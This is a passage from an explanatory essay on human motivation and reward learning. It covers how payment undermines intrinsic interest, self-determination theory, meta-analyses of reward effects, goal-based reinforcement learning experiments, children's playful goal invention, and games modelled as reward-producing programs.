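Critics doubt that rationalisation is as powerful as this suggests. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, re-examined the classic studies and found modest effects. Festinger and Carlsmith's best result was a difference of 1.4 points on an 11-point scale. Ratings in the holiday experiment moved by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. Stafford also questions what some of the studies show. In one, shoppers picked a favourite from four identical pairs of stockings and cited its quality, though its position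 on the table had influenced their choice. Their implausible answers may have been a reasonable response to a psychologist's question that they had no way to answer.

In another commentary, *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) dispute the benefit. They suggest that people who bring their beliefs into line with their actions may become easier for others to predict without becoming more often right. In choice blindness, for example, a person who explains why she picked a face she didn't choose is drawing information from the experimenter's sleight of hand rather than from her own instincts. Cushman claims only that rationalisation helps on average, but nobody has measured the average effect. For a theory of goals, the safest conclusion is that people's own behaviour can shift their preferences, usually by a little.

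### Paying people for what they already enjoy

In the 1960s, most psychologists expected payment to add to whatever interest people already had in an activity, and the behaviour to return to its original level when the payment ended. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, suspected that it would fall below that level, because people who had been solving puzzles for fun would come to see themselves as solving them for the money.

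Deci (*Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, 1971) tested this with 24 students and a puzzle called Soma, which involves fitting blocks together to match a picture. Each student attended three sessions on different days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could read magazines, carry on with the puzzles or do anything else, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Time spent on a task during a free-choice period like this became the standard behavioural measure of intrinsic motivation.

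In the second session, 12 of the students earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them there was no money left. The other 12 never heard about payment. *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Lavorata, 2013) reports that the change in puzzle time from the first session to the third differed by 77.6 seconds between the two groups. That is a sizeable part of eight minutes, but with so few students the result was only marginally significant.

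Deci also ran a field experiment at a student newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. One team got 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, that team barely got faster, while the unpaid team continued to improve. In a third experiment, again with 24 students and the puzzles, he gave praise instead of money. The students he praised kept their interest, while the others lost some of theirs.

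Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico are sympathetic to this work, since Richard Ryan developed the resulting theory with Deci. But they write in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) that the 1971 paper would very likely not get published today, because its samples were so small and its findings shaky.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better-controlled study of nursery-school children, *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They derived their prediction from Bem's theory and called it the overjustification hypothesis, because a reward would give the children more reasons to draw than they needed. They selected 51 children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate. The second was promised nothing but received the same certificate as a surprise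 after drawing. The third drew and received nothing.

One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and watched from behind a one-way mirror. The children who had drawn for a promised award spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7% for children with no award and 18.1% for those who got the award as a surprise. Both award groups received the same certificate, so the promise must have put the children off, rather than the certificate itself.

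The effect doesn't seem to need much reflection, because it appears even in toddlers, who are unlikely to reason that they must not like helping if they did it for a reward. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) in which toddlers of about 20 months readily helped an adult pick up dropped objects. Each time they helped, some received a cube that operated a jingling toy, while others got only thanks or no response. When the children later had more chances to help, those who had received cubes helped less often.

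### The three needs in self-determination theory

Deci and Ryan's explanation grew into self-determination theory, which holds that all people have three basic psychological needs. Competence is the sense of being effective and having chances to use and extend one's abilities. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions come from oneself or fit one's own values. Relatedness is the feeling of connection to other people. When an activity satisfies the needs for competence and autonomy, people will pursue it without pay.

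The theory explains the loss of interest by distinguishing two aspects of a reward. The controlling aspect pressures people to act in a certain way, so they no longer feel their actions are their own. The informational aspect shows them how well they are doing and can make them feel more competent. A dollar per puzzle is mostly controlling, so it should reduce interest, while praise is mostly informational and should increase it. Money that doesn't depend on the task should do little harm, and Deci found in a 1972 experiment that paying people just for turning up did not reduce their interest in the puzzles.

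This explanation would be circular if its defenders called a reward controlling whenever it reduced interest, so researchers have to decide which rewards are controlling before they see the results. Ryan, Mims and Koestner did this in *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context* (1983), in which 96 students worked on puzzles under different reward conditions. Positive feedback raised interest when the experimenter gave it as information, but not when it came with pressure to perform.

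Evidence on autonomy also comes from studies without rewards. *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008) combined 41 studies and found that giving people a choice increased their intrinsic motivation, effort and performance. Choices that made no difference to the task had a stronger effect than choices between tasks. This suggests people may value choosing for its own sake, not just because it lets them pick something better.

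### How large the effect is

Psychologists have argued about this for three decades, mainly through meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that rewards in general don't reduce intrinsic motivation. They found that praise increases it and that the only harm, which they considered minimal, comes from promising people a tangible reward simply for doing a task. Cameron and Robert Eisenberger went further in 1996, calling the damage from rewards largely a myth.

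Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) replied with *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, which covered 128 studies. They accused their opponents of using wrong numbers and misclassifying experiments. They also objected to pooling interesting tasks with dull ones, since payment can't destroy people's interest in a task they already find dull. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Cameron's group published another meta-analysis the same year and again found that rewards do little harm in general.

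A larger analysis, Lehtivuori (2023), *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, combined 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table compares its results with those from 1999. The numbers are values of d, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, in standard deviations. At d = −0.4, the average rewarded person spends less free time on the task than about two-thirds of unrewarded people.

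| What earned the reward | Free choice, Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Free choice, Lehtivuori | Reported interest, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 | not significant |
| Doing well | −0.28 | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| No tangible reward, only positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.26 |

Lehtivuori found that unexpected rewards (−0.04) and rewards that didn't depend on the task (+0.10) had no significant effect on free choice, as self-determination theory predicts. The agreement with the 1999 results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two analyses share many experiments and Lehtivuori followed the earlier team's method. The analysis also covers only published studies, and journals may have rejected experiments that found no effect. Still, the pattern across types of reward would be hard to explain if rewards never undermined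 motivation.

The gap between behaviour and reported interest is a problem for the self-perception explanation. If people returned to a task less often because they had concluded they didn't like it, they should say so when asked. Instead, the effect on reported interest is small, and it is slightly positive for people who earned a reward by doing well. Questionnaires may be too crude to detect the change, or people may be polite about a task in front of the researcher. But rewards may also change what people do without changing what they believe about their tastes.

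The laboratory results don't fully carry over to jobs. Across workplace studies, Lehtivuori found almost no correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation (0.05), though it was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees saw the pay as more controlling than informational. Base salary correlated positively with intrinsic motivation (0.19). These studies were observational, and employers who pay well may also offer more interesting work. Employees were also still receiving the pay, while the laboratory effect appears after rewards stop.

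Some newer experiments have found no effect. van den Berg, Zou and colleagues (2023) offered online workers bonuses of up to $10 for doing well in a visual memory test, and the size of the bonus affected neither intrinsic motivation nor performance. The test was repetitive, so the workers may not have enjoyed it much to begin with. In contrast, Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, found that offering donors a thank-you gift can reduce giving even while the gift is still on offer. Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the result in 2024.

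Rewards can also help to create an interest. Bardach (2025) argues that a reward may get someone to start learning about a subject, and that the growing knowledge then becomes rewarding in itself. After that, further incentives may weaken the interest. A child who opens a chess book only because she was promised a treat has no interest to lose at first, but she may have one a year later.

### The effect in the brain

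Kou Murayama and colleagues (2010) looked for the effect in the brain's reward system. Participants played a game that people find surprisingly enjoyable, trying to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. In Ryan and colleagues' account of the experiment, half of the 28 participants knew they would earn money for each success. The others expected no money but received a comparable sum afterward as a surprise. Both groups later played a second session in the scanner, knowing that success would earn them nothing. Each session also included a free-choice period outside the scanner.

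During the first session, the striatum and midbrain, which are central to the dopamine system, responded more to success than to failure in both groups. So success was rewarding even without money, though the response was larger in the group earning money. In the second session, the response was weaker among people who had earned money than among those who had received the surprise. The people who had earned money also played less in their free time, and across participants, those with weaker brain activity tended to play less.

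The study shows that the effect extends beyond what people say about themselves. But with 14 people in each group, the size of the correlation is uncertain, and the scans can't show whether the weaker response caused the loss of interest or resulted from it. They also don't show why the response was weaker. Participants may have felt less autonomy, or they may have been disappointed that success no longer earned money.

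### Why adding up rewards isn't enough

In the simplest reinforcement learning model, payment and enjoyment add up. Suppose each solved puzzle gives a student 1 unit of enjoyment, and payment adds 2. With enough paid puzzles, the student's estimate of a puzzle's worth rises from 1 to 3. When the payment stops, the next puzzle produces a prediction error of 1 − 3 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to 2.8, and after ten unpaid puzzles it is about 1.7. It keeps falling towards 1 but never goes below it. If the student understands at once that the money has gone, the estimate might drop straight to 1. Either way, the student should choose the puzzle at least as often as someone who was never paid, so if the free-choice results are sound, this version of the model is wrong.

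A reward theorist can repair the theory in several ways. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat payment as information. An employer or parent often knows more about a task than the person doing it, and has more reason to offer a bonus if the task is unpleasant. Suppose a child thinks there is a 30% chance that a new chore is unpleasant, and knows that adults offer money for 80% of unpleasant chores but only 20% of pleasant ones. An offer of money raises the child's estimate that the chore is unpleasant to 63%. The bonus may still get the chore done, but the child will have a lower opinion of the chore once the bonus stops.

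Bénabou and Tirole's account explains why a promised reward has a different effect from a surprise. A promise suggests that the adult thought the child needed persuading, whereas a gift afterwards does not. The account also explains the effect of praise, which gives people good news about their ability. The reward function stays the same, because payment changes only what people believe about the task. The explanation is less convincing for people who already know the task. The nursery children had chosen to draw before anyone offered them a certificate, and they knew at least as well as any adult whether drawing was fun. The account could still apply if people are as unsure of their own tastes as Bem thought, but then it would face the same difficulty with reported interest.

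Another possible repair is a contrast effect, in which a reward feels worse if it is smaller than what came before. Solving a puzzle for nothing may be disappointing after earning a dollar for it. This would account for Deci's puzzle experiment, the toddlers who no longer got a cube and the weaker brain response to unpaid success. The surprise payment in the stopwatch game fits too, because those players never learned to expect money for each success. It is harder to explain why the surprise certificate did no harm in the nursery, since both award groups had drawn and then received an award exactly once. A contrast effect should also fade as people get used to the new situation, but the children's loss of interest was still there a week or more later. Contrast with a past payment also can't explain why donors give less when they are first offered a gift.

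Satiation, the idea that paid people do more of the task and get tired of it, could explain part of Deci's result if payment led the students to spend more time on the puzzles. But all the nursery children drew for the same short session, and only those promised an award lost interest. Satiation also can't explain why praise, which encourages people to do more, leaves their interest intact or raises it.

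A reward theorist could instead accept self-determination theory and count autonomy as a reward alongside enjoyment and money. A payment that feels controlling would then take away some of the reward for doing the task. This account covers the widest range of findings, including the differences between types of reward. But the pressure ends when the payment does, so people should get their autonomy back and return to the task as before. To explain why they don't, the theorist has to assume that they still see the puzzle as work. The reward then depends on how a person interprets the activity, and a model that lists only outcomes such as solved puzzles and dollars leaves that out.

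None of this shows that people control their rewards, since the students did not decide to lose interest. The rule that determines the rewards could even stay fixed, as long as it takes into account what people think they are doing and why.

An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations by letting participants toss a coin to decide who gets paid. If payment works as information, the loss of interest should disappear, because participants can't learn anything about the task from an offer that depends on a coin. If it works through control, the loss should remain, because the winners would still have to solve puzzles to earn their money. A loss caused by a contrast effect would also remain at first, but it should fade over the following weeks, which repeated free-choice periods could measure.

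## How a goal becomes a reward signal

The payment experiments suggest that what people find rewarding depends partly on how they interpret an activity, but nobody in those experiments set out to change their own rewards. The psychologist Anne Collins and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have studied a more direct case by asking whether a meaningless picture can work as a reward simply because an experimenter has just named it as the goal.

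Psychologists usually recognise two kinds of reward. Primary rewards, such as food and water, satisfy bodily needs. Secondary rewards, such as money or points, gain their value from repeated pairing with other rewards. An abstract picture that someone has never seen before is neither. If people can learn from it as they learn from points, its value must come from somewhere else.

### Learning from a picture

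*Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people learned by trial and error which choices worked best. Sometimes a good choice tended to bring points, and at other times a fractal, an intricate computer-generated pattern, that the researchers had labelled as the goal. According to the study's preprint, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), people saw each fractal only once, so it had no chance to gain value through repetition. People still learned from the fractals, though less well than from points.

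In the later version of the task, from *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), each participant had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures, for example of vegetables. Every trial began with two fractals on the screen, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". Then one of the six pictures appeared, and the participant pressed a key. The right key always brought up the goal fractal and a wrong key always brought up the nongoal fractal, this time without labels.

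To learn anything from this, a participant has to keep the goal fractal in working memory, the small store that holds information for immediate use. When the outcome appears, the participant compares it with the remembered goal. A match gives a reward r of 1 and a mismatch gives 0. The participant then uses r to update Q, an estimate of how good it is to press that key for that picture:

δ = r − Q

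new Q = Q + αδ

This is the learning rule from the textbook model, with α as the learning rate. The term for future value drops out because each trial ends with the outcome. With three keys to choose from, Q might start at 0.33. Suppose someone presses J for the carrot and a blue spiral appears. If the spiral was the goal, δ is 0.67, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises Q to 0.40. If the spiral was the nongoal, δ is −0.33 and Q falls to 0.30. The same picture after the same action therefore raises or lowers Q depending on the person's goal.

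### Goal signals in the brain

People could have worked out the correct key presses by reasoning, without anything like a reward, so McDougle and colleagues also scanned their brains. They found reliable reward-like signals in dopamine circuits when the goal fractals appeared. Molinaro and Collins, summarising the imaging results, add that these signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and control, had been more engaged while people took in the goal. That fits the idea that one brain system holds the goal and determines what counts as a reward for another, although a correlation can't establish this.

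The signals for points and for fractals may not have been equally strong. In the dorsomedial striatum, the prediction error for goal fractals did not reach statistical significance. But a whole-brain comparison found no difference between the two conditions, so it is unclear whether the signals differed in strength.

Other research suggests that goals matter even when ordinary rewards are available. In most experiments on choice, people try to pick the best option, so the most valuable option is also the one that best serves their goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated value from goal fit by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. An option's fit with the goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than its reward value did, though the researchers could still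 detect separate signals of expected reward.

In *The Reward Positivity Signals a Goal Prediction Error*, James Cavanagh and Clay Holroyd make a similar case about a brain response that scalp electrodes detect just after feedback. Researchers commonly take this response to reflect the reward prediction error. Cavanagh and Holroyd argue that it occurs only when an outcome is better than expected, and that it tracks success at a goal.

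### Why people learn less well from goal pictures

People learn less from a goal fractal than from a point, which seems odd if a goal can turn anything into a reward. Molinaro and Collins tested three possible reasons: people might forget or fail to recognise the goal, holding it in mind might use up memory they need for learning, or the fractal might feel less rewarding.

They ran the task in two versions. In one, with 90 participants, the goal and nongoal fractals changed on every trial. People pressed the right key 79% of the time when they were earning points and 65% when they were pursuing fractals. Guessing would have given 33%. The other version, with 93 participants, used the same two fractals throughout. Accuracy was again 79% for points but rose to 76% for fractals. Most of the gap between points and fractals disappeared when people no longer had to take in a new goal every few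 seconds.

To check whether people were missing the goal, the researchers asked them to "collect" each point or goal fractal by pressing an extra key. People rarely made mistakes, and those who made more mistakes with fractals than with points didn't show a larger gap in learning.

The evidence about memory is mixed. People who did well on a separate test of working memory had higher learning rates for both points and fractals, but memory scores did not predict the gap between the two. An early version of the brain-imaging study, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reported a more selective link between learning from goals and executive function, the set of abilities that includes working memory. The improvement when the goal stayed the same is stronger evidence that learning from goals places demands on memory.

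There was also some sign that getting the goal fractal was less rewarding than getting a point. People in the fixed-fractal version rated how rewarding each felt on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the goal fractal 3.41 and the point 3.60. In the model that best fitted their choices, a goal fractal was worth 0.94 of a point on average, but the range of uncertainty included equal value.

People in that version also came to like the goal fractal. They had no preference before they were told which fractal was the goal, but by the end they liked it more than the other by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. So a picture that begins as a stand-in for success may gain some value of its own.

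### Turning a goal into a simple rule

A fixed goal might be easier to learn from because people get used to the picture, or because they find a simpler way to recognise it. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, argue for the second explanation. They define a compressed reward function as a rule that keeps only what a person needs to recognise success. If the goal fractal is purple and the other one isn't, the rule can be "purple is good", and the person doesn't need to remember the swirls. Such a rule takes up little working memory. With practice, it can move into long-term memory and work automatically, which leaves more working memory free for learning the keys.

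They compare this to learning chess. A beginner may try to remember a particular winning position, with the queen on d5, and later replace it with a general rule such as controlling the centre.

Their first experiment tested whether learning gets harder when there are more goals to compress. Fifty-four students worked through six blocks of trials. In two blocks they earned points, and in the other four the goals came from a set of one, two, three or four pairs of fractals. Accuracy fell steadily as the set grew from one pair to four. The labelled pair appeared at the start of every trial, so participants had to remember only one pair at a time, and the size of the set should not have mattered if they had treated each trial's goal separately.

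Even with a single pair, people learned less well from goal fractals than from points, by somewhere between 3 and 10 percentage points. Failing to recognise success does not explain the difference, because people were about as good at collecting goal fractals as at collecting points, however many pairs there were. Apparently they kept track of the whole set of goals although the task didn't require it.

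With more fractals, people can also confuse them more easily, and each one appears less often. The second experiment, with 51 students, therefore kept the number of pictures and their frequency the same and changed only the rule that separated goals from nongoals. It used eight simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were full or empty. In some blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals, for instance when every full figure was a goal. In others, people needed all three features. For example, the goals might be a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Two features are not enough here, because a full orange figure is a goal only if it is a diamond.

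People learned the keys better when one feature was enough, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, although nobody had told them to look for a rule. This is the most direct evidence for compression, but people also made more mistakes in recognising goals when the rule was complicated, so they may have learned less partly because they misread their feedback. The advantage of the simple rule remained when Molinaro and Collins accounted for mistakes people had made the last time they saw the same picture. They also found no significant link between how much a person's recognition worsened and how much their learning did, though a study of this size could miss a modest link.

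Someone who recognises success automatically should press the collection key sooner, so collection speed gave another clue. In the second experiment, people took 422 milliseconds on average to collect in the first set of goal blocks and 316 in the second, which reused the same figures. The improvement was greater when one feature was enough. In both experiments, people also tended to learn better in the conditions where they collected faster. The time they took to choose a key had little or no such relationship with learning, so general effort or tiredness is a less likely explanation.

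Molinaro and Collins then fitted models to the choices. A model that linked faster collection to a higher learning rate α fitted better than one that linked it to less random choices. If the first model is right, a demanding goal mostly interferes with how people learn from an outcome and has less effect on how they choose afterwards.

### Simpler explanations and remaining doubts

Four more experiments addressed simpler explanations of the results. Experiments 3 and 4 were new analyses of the two 2023 versions of the task. They again provided evidence against occasional lapses as the explanation. They also showed that people with a constant goal at first learned less well than they did from points, but eventually learned about as efficiently.

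Goal pictures might gain value just by repeatedly appearing alongside success, as money presumably did. Experiment 5 tested this by showing some goal pictures more often than others, but people learned no better from the frequent ones. Molinaro and Collins think repetition can't help when there are too many goals to hold in working memory, but probably does when there are few.

A goal's history affects learning, which is evidence against the other extreme, that naming a goal gives it value immediately and without effort. In experiment 6, some pictures kept the same label throughout while others switched between goal and nongoal. The number of goals and how often each appeared stayed the same. People learned less well when the labels switched. Switching may have prevented them from forming a stable rule, or they may have confused a picture's current label with its earlier one.

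Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their evidence on collection speed is correlational. Good learners might collect faster because they already expect to see the goal. They also have no formal model of how people form a compressed rule or move it into long-term memory. Their participants were undergraduates at one university, and they excluded 13 of the 67 people who finished the first experiment and 20 of the 71 who finished the second, mostly for inattention. The feedback was always accurate, but feedback outside a laboratory often isn't. The researchers also chose every goal, and they would like to see whether compression occurs with goals that people set for themselves.

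### The same payoff in two contexts

People seem to apply their own goals even when an experimenter offers ordinary rewards. Getting $1 feels good if the alternative was nothing and disappointing if the alternative was $10. Psychologists call this context-sensitive valuation, and it is a problem for any model in which the reward is simply the amount received.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people in such situations aim for the best available outcome and get an internal reward for achieving it. The reward they learn from is then a mixture:

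reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × amount received

The goal signal is 1 if the person got the best available outcome and 0 otherwise. The weight ω (omega) ranges from 0, where only the amount matters, to 1, where only the goal signal matters.

Suppose ω is 0.5 and, to put both parts on the same scale, $10 counts as 1 and $1 as 0.1. When the possible payoffs are $0 and $1, getting $1 achieves the goal and is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. When they are $1 and $10, getting $1 misses the goal and is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, an eleventh as much.

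This can lead to poor decisions later, as in an experiment by Bavard and colleagues with 800 people. Participants first learned to choose between symbols in fixed pairs, some with a prize of 10 points and others with a prize of 1 point. The better symbol in each pair won the prize 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The researchers then paired the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, with the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. Participants chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time.

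The mixture explains this mistake. If 10 points count as 1, ω stays at 0.5, and every prize comes with the goal signal, the 1-point symbol gives a reward of 0.55 on 75% of tries, an average of about 0.41. The 10-point symbol gives a reward of 1 on 25% of tries, an average of 0.25. A learner who went by points alone would average 0.075 from the 1-point symbol and 0.25 from the 10-point symbol, and would correctly choose the 10-point symbol.

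The main competing explanation, range adaptation, involves no goals. In that model, people judge each payoff by where it falls between the worst and best in its context:

reward = (amount − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

This also makes $1 feel better in the first context, where it is the maximum, than in the second, where it is the minimum. The two models diverge when there is an option in between. If three options are worth about 14, 50 and 86 points, range adaptation gives the middle one a reward of 0.5, halfway up the scale. In the goal model, 50 points is a failure just as 14 is, and its only value is the points themselves. Molinaro and Collins tested these payoffs in a preregistered experiment, committing to their plan beforehand. The goal model described people's behaviour better, and the result held up in a new sample and in a control experiment.

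In Bavard's data the goal model also did best overall, but it best described only about 34% of participants. Range adaptation best described 19%, and a model that learns from points alone best described 8%. The average ω was 0.56, so the goal model gave the goal signal slightly more weight than the points. ω was higher among people who also saw how many points the rejected option would have given, which makes sense if this helped them tell whether they had made the best choice. However, Molinaro and Collins inferred the goal from people's choices rather than measuring it directly, and people may differ in their goals.

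### Goals also shape what people notice and do

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023), Molinaro and Collins argue that a goal influences the states and actions in reinforcement learning as well as the reward. They ask readers to imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The first watches for faces and jackets, can stop or turn back, and is pleased to see a familiar hat. The second watches the gates, considers different ways of taking each turn, and may not notice the hat. A model that gave both skiers the same states, actions and rewards would miss these differences.

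Goals can affect how the brain represents states. In one study, people in a scanner imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several brain areas reflected how useful an object was for the current purpose, rather than just what the object was. Goals can also distort what people see. In another experiment, people earned money for accurately judging whether an ambiguous image contained more of a face or more of a scene. When they were also promised a bonus if the correct answer was "face", they saw more faces, although the bonus didn't depend on what they reported.

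In one experiment, people headed for one of two equally distant targets on a grid. Partway there, an apparently random disruption left them nearer to the other target. Switching would have been quicker, but people usually carried on towards the one they had picked. In a separate study, children fetched objects efficiently when asked to, but when asked to do it playfully they added unnecessary steps, such as following a pattern on the floor. These steps make sense if the goal is to have fun, even though they are an inefficient way to fetch the object.

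*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people use different values when selecting a goal than after committing to one, which may explain why they stick with it. If so, someone halfway to a goal may no longer be comparing it with the alternatives. The paper also argues that working backwards from a goal to the necessary actions takes less computation than imagining where every possible action would lead.

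In *Goal-free sensory encoding and learning*, Smit, Quek and colleagues accept much of this but think it overstates how much goals affect perception. They cite recordings that track brain activity from moment to moment. For roughly the first 150 to 200 milliseconds after an image appears, the brain's response is much the same whatever the viewer is trying to do. In one study, people looked at two overlapping striped patterns and had to report the orientation of only one. Their brains initially represented both equally, and the relevant one gained an advantage only after about 230 milliseconds. This is compatible with the scanner studies, because scans are too slow to distinguish the first response from later feedback.

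They also argue that some learning needs no goal. Artificial neural networks that learn only from similarities between images, without any task or reward, come to represent whether things are alive and how large they are, much as human vision does. The brain might learn in the same way, though the networks' success doesn't prove that it does. An infant's goals may determine what it looks at, but its brain's early processing of the image appears to be largely automatic.

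The reply limits the claim about states but not the claim about rewards. Someone without a goal can see a fractal but can't tell from looking at it whether it is worth 1 or 0. Molinaro and Collins themselves note that their account is also somewhat circular. If goals determine what people value, and people choose goals by how much they value them, the account still has to explain why a person picks one goal over another.

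### What changes in the reinforcement learning model

None of these experiments requires a new learning rule. Once a person has judged an outcome to be a success or a failure, the usual update describes fairly well what they learn from it. The brain scans suggest that some of the usual mechanisms are involved, but don't show that people literally compute prediction errors in this task. Molinaro and Collins (2026) expect that the reinforcement learning part of their model also captures some of what working memory does, and they add a habit-like component that doesn't depend on outcomes. That component comes from other work by Collins, which proposes habit and working memory as an alternative explanation of how people learn from rewards.

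The experiment violates the assumption that the reward for each outcome is fixed before learning starts. The blue spiral had no reward value until the experimenter labelled it, and new labels could change that value on the next trial. A fixed rule could still work if the current goal were part of the state, so that meeting it always earned a reward of 1. But that rule doesn't explain why four goals should be harder to learn from than one, or why a complicated definition of success should be harder than a simple one. Both difficulties make sense if people have to build the reward function themselves, with limited memory.

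The experiments provide less evidence about whether learners control what rewards them. Participants adopted goals that the researchers gave them, which shows that they could change what worked as a reward, but not that they would do so on their own initiative. The ω model suggests that people also bring goals nobody has given them, and that their control over reward is partial. If ω is below 1, $10 is worth more than $1 even to someone who had hoped for $100.

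Practice may also make a flexible reward rigid. Once a compressed rule has moved into long-term memory, a person can apply it without thinking about the goal behind it, so it works much like the fixed reward function in the textbook. Molinaro and Collins connect this with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which people come to pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer value it stood for. For example, someone who starts counting steps to get healthier may end up walking around at midnight just to reach 10,000.

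## How people invent goals and choose among them

The participants who learned from fractals were pursuing goals that researchers had chosen for them. Outside the laboratory, people also set themselves goals that nobody asked for and that serve no obvious purpose. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. To explain such cases, a theory of motivation has to account for how people come up with goals and why they pursue some and not others.

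### Making an easy task harder

Children do something similar when they play. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested 38 four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. In one room, the researchers put a cup of pencils on a low desk and stuck more pencils to the wall, some so high that the children had to jump for them. In another, they put a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. Each child fetched an item from one room as a favour to the experimenter and an item from the other as part of a game.

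Of the 38 children, 31 took the easy route when asked for help, but 25 did something harder when invited to play. The contrast was clearest with the stickers. All 19 children walked straight to the box when helping, but 12 of 19 took a longer way when playing. Six children went around the spiral twice, one went around five times and one did it backwards. With the pencils, 13 of 19 children took one from the wall when playing and 7 of 19 when helping, a difference that could be due to chance.

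The children acted systematically. Those who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. Chu and Schulz call this conditional rationality, which means pursuing a goal efficiently once you have adopted it, however odd the goal.

A further experiment made the useful task benefit the child, in case children are simply more efficient when someone else needs the result. A ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of 12. In another version, a music button could be on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. When the children needed the ball or the music to work a toy, only 9 of 40 started with the larger set, compared with 24 of 40 in a game of hide-and-seek. In a replication, the numbers were 10 and 30 out of 40. Most of the children who picked the harder search had correctly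 said beforehand that the other one would be easier. Three-year-olds usually chose the larger set in both situations and couldn't reliably tell which search was easier.

In a model where people maximise reward minus effort, the detour makes no sense. Suppose the stickers are worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.02. Walking five steps straight to the box leaves 0.9, while walking 25 steps around the spiral leaves 0.5. A child who prefers the spiral must get at least 0.4 in extra reward from following it, and she gets it only when she is playing. She seems to have changed what counts as a reward, without anyone telling her that the spiral mattered.

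However, an adult had told these children what to fetch and invited them to play, and the word "game" may suggest adding an obstacle. The researchers had also supplied the spiral. The children therefore invented an extra condition for success rather than a whole goal.

Chu and Schulz doubt that practising skills fully explains play, because children take on needless difficulties even when they have already mastered the movements involved. They suggest that play helps children think. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) develops this idea, arguing that even a foolish or unachievable goal contains information that helps a person think and plan. A child who decides to cross the dining room without touching the floor has a reason to think about how far apart the chairs are and whether a cushion would slide. The goal suggests which ideas to consider and gives her a way to check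 them. Other people can later use her solution for their own purposes, so a useless goal can still add something useful to a culture.

The experiments show that children make tasks harder for themselves, but not that they think better as a result. To test whether they do, researchers could give some children the playful version of a task and others the useful version, and see which group finds more solutions to a new problem.

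### Invented games as programs

To collect and compare whole goals, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a game for one player, with a scoring system (*Goals as reward-producing programs*, 2025). They translated the resulting 98 games by hand into short computer programs. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score.

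One participant's game was to throw a ball at a wall and then catch or touch it. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
success =
    player holds a ball
    then ball is in the air and touches a wall
    then player holds or touches the same ball

score = number of successes
```

The score rises from 0 to 1 if the player catches the ball, but stays at 0 if the ball hits the wall and rolls under the bed. The program counts holding a ball only as part of the right sequence. The program is a reward function, but a participant wrote its rule, and the rule depends on a series of events instead of a single outcome.

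Writing the games this way let the researchers count their parts. They found 126 different structures, such as "the player holds an object" or "an object is moving and nobody is holding it". The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once. People seem to build new goals mostly from familiar parts and add something unusual. The one-off structures are weaker evidence of creativity than they may seem, because about half the different words in an ordinary text also appear only once.

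People also used common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. One person who wanted to throw a beach ball said it should land on top of the bin, since it was too big to fit inside.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It has two parts:

- A scoring formula estimates how human-like a game is from 89 features, such as its length and whether anyone had managed a similar action in the room. To set the formula's weights, the researchers compared each human game with 1,024 damaged copies, in which they had replaced a random part.
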